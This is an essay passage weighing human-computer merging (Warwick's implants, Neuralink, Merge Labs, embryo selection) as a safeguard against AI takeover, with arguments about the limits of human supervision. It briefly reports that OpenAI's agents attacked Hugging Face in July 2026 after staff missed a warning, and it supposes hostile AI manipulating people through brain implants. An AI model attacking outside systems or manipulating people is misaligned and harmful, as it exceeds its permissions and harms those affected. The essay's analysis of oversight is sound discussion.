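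The link between the Warwicks did carry a message, but a very small one that Irena could also have sent by tapping Kevin on the shoulder. If Kevin knew that she would move her hand between one and four times, he could count the pulses to tell which of four messages she had sent.

These experiments showed that an adult can learn to use a new kind of sensory signal, although the only subject was Warwick, a healthy volunteer who was also running the research. They did not test whether an implant made him more intelligent. An ultrasonic sense might help someone cross a dark room, but it would not help them plan or reason. In *The Diminishing Human-Machine Interface* (2013), Warwick listed better memory and thinking in many dimensions as realistic future benefits, but his experiments had not attempted either.

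### Hawking, Musk and Altman

Stephen Hawking also argued for merging humans with computers. In a 2001 interview with the German magazine Focus, he warned that computers were improving much faster than human minds and might take over. He wanted scientists to connect brains directly to computers as soon as possible, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it. He also recommended improving humans through genetic engineering.

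Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to build *brain-computer interfaces*, devices that pass signals between the nervous system and a computer. He argued that people with smartphones were already partly cyborgs, but that their thumbs were a very slow connection. When he presented the company's work in 2019, he said that even a harmless AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough link would give them the option of merging with it. Vance writes in *The Merge*, a LIFE article about Neuralink's first patient, that Musk thinks humans and machines will become one.

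Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in a 2017 essay that a merger of humans and machines was probably the best outcome humanity could hope for. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. The company hopes to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes implanted in the brain. The funding shows that investors are interested, but the company launched as a research laboratory with no product, so there is not yet evidence from it of what merging can do.

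### What Neuralink's patients can do

Neuralink has published far more results. Its surgeons place a device in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain. The electrodes record activity in areas that control the hands and arms, and software learns which patterns match which intended movements. A paralysed person starts by trying to move a hand to control a cursor. After a few minutes, the company says, they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

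The first patient received Neuralink's implant in January 2024. Neuralink had 21 participants by the end of January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and seven of them had their operations at one London hospital, according to UCLH (2026). By November there were more than 30. One participant has played the video game GTA 6, pressing a controller button by imagining tapping his ring finger, according to Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6*. Another, who has a severe speech impairment, used the implant to speak to his wife on the phone in a synthetic voice. RBC-Ukraine's *Управління iPhone силою думки* notes that Neuralink gave no figures for how accurately it decodes speech.

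In November 2026 Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this does not mean the agency has approved the implant itself.

### Measuring the speed of an interface

Researchers often test an interface by asking someone to select one target after another from a grid. They then calculate

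bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

where N is the number of targets. A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so choosing among 1,024 equally likely targets conveys 10 bits. The formula subtracts 1 from N because it treats one target as a delete key. It subtracts wrong selections because the user would have to spend a selection undoing each one.

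Suppose the grid has 1,225 targets, and in one minute a person makes 53 correct selections and 3 wrong ones. That is 50 net correct selections, and log₂(1,224) is about 10.26, so the speed is 10.26 × 50 ÷ 60, or about 8.5 bits per second. Doubling the number of targets would add only one bit to each selection, and the person would probably make more mistakes.

The table compares several ways of communicating. The figure for speech comes from a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues and is an average over 17 languages.

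| Method | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Ruffini's brain-to-brain link | 0.03 |
| The worked example above | 8.5 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8–10 |
| Nick, a Neuralink participant | More than 10 |
| Speech | About 39 |

The comparison with speech is rough because Coupé's team accounted for listeners' ability to partly predict the next syllable, whereas the grid test treats every target as equally likely. Words per minute are easier to compare. Neuralink's fastest typists reached 40 words a minute, and people in conversation speak about 150.

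Moving a cursor with brain signals is a huge improvement for someone who cannot move. A healthy person could do as well with a mouse, and better by talking. No ordinary human can move a cursor with brain signals alone, as Warwick would point out, but this ability doesn't yet let healthy people tell a computer more than they could before.

### Is bandwidth what limits people?

Musk's argument depends on the connection being the bottleneck. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology disputed this in a 2024 paper, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimated that human senses take in about a billion bits per second, but people act on only about 10, whether typing or playing video games. They put speech in the same range because they count much of language as predictable. If they are right, the brain itself makes choices slowly, and most of a faster connection's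 capacity would go unused.

Supervising a machine also requires very little output from the supervisor. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to review an AI system's plan, spending 55 minutes reading and thinking and 5 typing a reply. An implant that made the typing instantaneous would save her about 8 per cent of her time. OpenAI's staff had an alert weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but they did not understand what it meant, and implants would not have helped them understand it.

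A supporter can reply that this covers only half of the idea, since a future implant could also put information into the brain. In 2002 Warwick imagined that people would learn a foreign language by buying the right chip. An engineer who could absorb a plan as quickly as a computer loads a file would be a better supervisor.

The neuroscientist John Chapin, who had steered rats by stimulating their brains, thought that sending thoughts from one person to another was "effectively impossible". He told Selim and Drinkell that simple movements are localised in one part of the brain, while abstract thought and emotion are spread throughout it. Warwick answered that stimulating certain areas already produces basic emotions such as fear, and that the brain is very good at adjusting to new signals. His own arm is some evidence for the second point, since he learned that more pulses meant a tighter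 grip, but this is much simpler than receiving an engineering plan.

Better hardware might narrow the gap. Neuralink's threads displace brain tissue, which makes it hard to keep adding more. *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (Inside BCI, 2026) describes a different design, which the company patented in November 2026. Surgeons would place lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain, and the neurons would grow into it. The device would read their activity with a camera or electrodes and send signals in with light. The patent is not evidence that the design works in people. Even if the design does work, someone will still have to discover which signals amount to understanding a plan.

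### A pair against a machine alone

Suppose an AI system takes 1 second to make a decision and its human partner takes 10 seconds to check it. The pair takes 11 seconds, 11 times as long as the machine alone. If engineers make the machine ten times faster, the pair takes 10.1 seconds, 101 times as long as the machine alone. Each increase in the machine's speed makes the human a greater handicap, however good the connection between them.

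In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a chess tournament that allowed players any help they liked, beating grandmasters who also had computers. For a while, a person who knew when to trust the program was an advantage, but programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

One reply is that the human does not have to check every move. She could set the goals and let the machine work out how to achieve them, so her speed would matter much less. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it is delegation, which doesn't require an implant. She could still make the same mistake as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

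Supporters may say that this treats person and machine as two parties when the aim is to make them one. If the AI became part of someone's mind, there would be nothing to supervise. But the person might then experience the AI's conclusions as her own ideas, which would be harder to doubt than the display that the Patriot crews in Iraq trusted. An outside observer might also be unable to tell whether the human half was still contributing anything.

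If humans would have loyal machines on their side, as Andrew argued, they could get that help through a screen and keyboard, without an implant. Supporters of merging therefore need to show that an implant would make the machines more loyal or humans better at directing them, but most argue only that it would make the connection faster.

### Who controls the implant?

Warwick's first implant let a computer track where he went in the building and when he left, he told CBS News in *Hello Mr. Chips*. Salon reported that government officials had contacted him about using implants in prisons and to track paedophiles. He said he had not felt watched, probably because the doors opened for him rather than closing. He also thought Orwell was probably right, and that people would "go headlong into it" because of the benefits.

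A brain implant would give its maker far more power than a door tag does. The company writes the software that interprets the signals, and the patient cannot easily change suppliers. Neuralink users can already say "Hey Neuralink" in their minds and give a command to Grok, an AI agent made by another of Musk's companies, which carries it out on their computer. This is very useful to people who can't use a keyboard, but it also puts a commercial AI system between what they intend and what happens.

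The greater danger would come from implants that can write to the brain. Warwick's father had severe agoraphobia until surgeons removed some of his brain cells, and Warwick concluded that small changes to a brain can transform a person, a possibility he found exciting. But anyone worried about machines manipulating people should hesitate to connect them directly to people's brains. A hostile system that can only send messages has to persuade its victims, who may refuse, while one that can alter their brains might not need to persuade them.

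Engineers could reduce these risks by building implants that only read signals, or by adding a switch that works without software. Patients could have a legal right to inspect the code or use another company's. But most of the features that would make merging powerful would also make it dangerous. A read-only implant, for example, is fairly safe but cannot give a person the understanding needed to match the machine.

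### Would augmented people protect the rest?

Warwick himself has given the strongest reasons to doubt that augmenting humans would keep them in charge. On Futures Podcast he imagined people with implants communicating by thought while an ordinary human made "silly noises" called speech. He expected them to give the speaker little attention. He asked Boran why augmented humans should listen to the others, and he told Scientific American that people who refused implants might become a subspecies, as cows are now.

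OpenMind's interviewer asked Warwick what could be done about inequality. He answered that Europeans had used new technology to exploit other countries, and that he expected the same to happen again. He said it would be nice to spread the technology around, but he doubted that would happen.

His argument has a serious problem. If the most intelligent party always dominates, augmented people will dominate everyone else, just as machines would have. If laws, numbers or affection can restrain the most intelligent party, they might also restrain machines, and humans would have less need to merge with machines.

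The best reply is that augmented people would start out as somebody's children, friends and neighbours, and would have grown up with human feelings, which nobody knows how to give a machine reliably. Ordinary people already live with others who are much cleverer or richer than they are, and mostly aren't treated like livestock. Making some people moderately more intelligent might therefore be quite safe. Warwick is less reassuring about large improvements. He told Salon that linking a brain to a computer changes a person's values and judgement, and he had felt strangely close to the computer after a few days with a tag that opened doors.

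Prices might also fall. Warwick compared implants to laser eye surgery, which would once have sounded crazy and is now routine. If implants followed the same path, the gap between augmented and ordinary people might last only a few decades. But the first people to get implants could use that time to make their advantage permanent.

### Would it arrive in time?

In 1999 Warwick called his work "a race against time". He later hoped to have a brain implant by 2015, and was still discussing one with his surgeon when he recorded the podcast. Charles Higgins, a neurobiologist at the University of Arizona, had pointed out that Warwick might struggle to find a doctor willing to operate without a medical reason.

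Progress has been faster since Neuralink began its trials, but very few people have its implant. If the number is 30 now and doubles every year, it will take about 15 years to reach a million. All of Neuralink's trials so far have been for people with disabilities. Regulators accept more risk for a patient who cannot speak than for a healthy person who wants to think faster, and nobody has yet shown that an implant can make anyone think faster.

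AI could plausibly speed up brain research, as supporters can argue, but the help would arrive as the machines became more capable, so humans would be relying on the systems they wanted to keep up with. AI also can't shorten the several years it takes to test whether an implant still works after that long.

A few augmented people might be enough to keep humans in charge, if they oversaw the most powerful AI systems. Augmenting only a few makes the timetable more realistic, but everyone else would then depend on how that group behaved.

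### Making people cleverer without machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, favour a different kind of augmentation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop its development. They suggest using the time gained to make some humans more intelligent by biological means. Those people might work out how to build a safe AI, or recognise that a proposed design would fail.

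Yudkowsky and Soares's plan combines Warwick's two safeguards but uses augmentation for a different purpose. Warwick wants augmented humans to keep up with the machines, while Yudkowsky and Soares want them to solve one very hard problem during a halt in AI development. The augmented people would not have to think as fast as a computer, and they would have no AI in their heads for anyone to tamper with.

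One possible method is embryo selection, in which a couple using in vitro fertilisation would have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. The best of ten embryos scores, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of the ten. If the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing the best one gains about 3 points. A much more predictive score, with a standard deviation of 5 points, would gain nearly 8. That is a useful advantage for a child, but it wouldn't produce a generation of people far beyond today's best researchers. Larger gains would probably require editing many genes at once or combining several rounds of selection, and neither is an established treatment.

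Embryo selection is also slow. A child born in 2030 would be 25 in 2055, so the treaty would have to last for decades. Genetic treatments for adults would be quicker if they worked, but many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is developing, so changing them later might achieve little.

More intelligent people might not be wiser or kinder. Some might decide to build the dangerous machine themselves, confident that they could control it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the project needs only a few suitable people, who could be chosen partly for their caution, and that a 30-year plan is better than none. But the plan depends almost entirely on the treaty, because the children will grow up too late if governments can't enforce a ban for that long. If governments can, the ban itself will already be keeping humans safe from superhuman AI for the time being.

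### Whose money builds the interfaces?

The armed forces have paid for much of the research behind implants. In 2003 DARPA was running a programme called Brain Machine Interfaces. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research had supported work in which monkeys controlled robot arms using signals from probes in their heads, according to The Village Voice. Defense One reported that the Pentagon also spent millions of dollars on research into communication between brains.

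DARPA's officials say that they want to help soldiers with brain or spinal injuries, but one told Horgan that, although the agency would not be putting electrodes into healthy people "anytime soon", it "leaves the door open to what's possible". In 2019 DARPA funded six teams to develop interfaces that able-bodied soldiers could use without surgery. Possible uses included controlling drones.

Roboticists who refuse military funding because they object to war can consistently refuse it for human augmentation too. Steve Potter turned down military grants for his rat-neuron robots. The choice is harder for those who also believe that merging with machines is humanity's best protection against a takeover. Refusing the money may delay that protection, but accepting it may help produce a soldier who steers a swarm of drones by thought, which is closer to what the Pentagon is paying for than a civilian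 who can keep up with AI.

A researcher who objects to military funding now has other sources of money. Neuralink raised $650 million from investors in 2025, and civilian agencies fund medical implants. Private money has its own drawbacks, though, because Musk and Altman also run companies racing to build the machines that the implants are supposed to protect people from.
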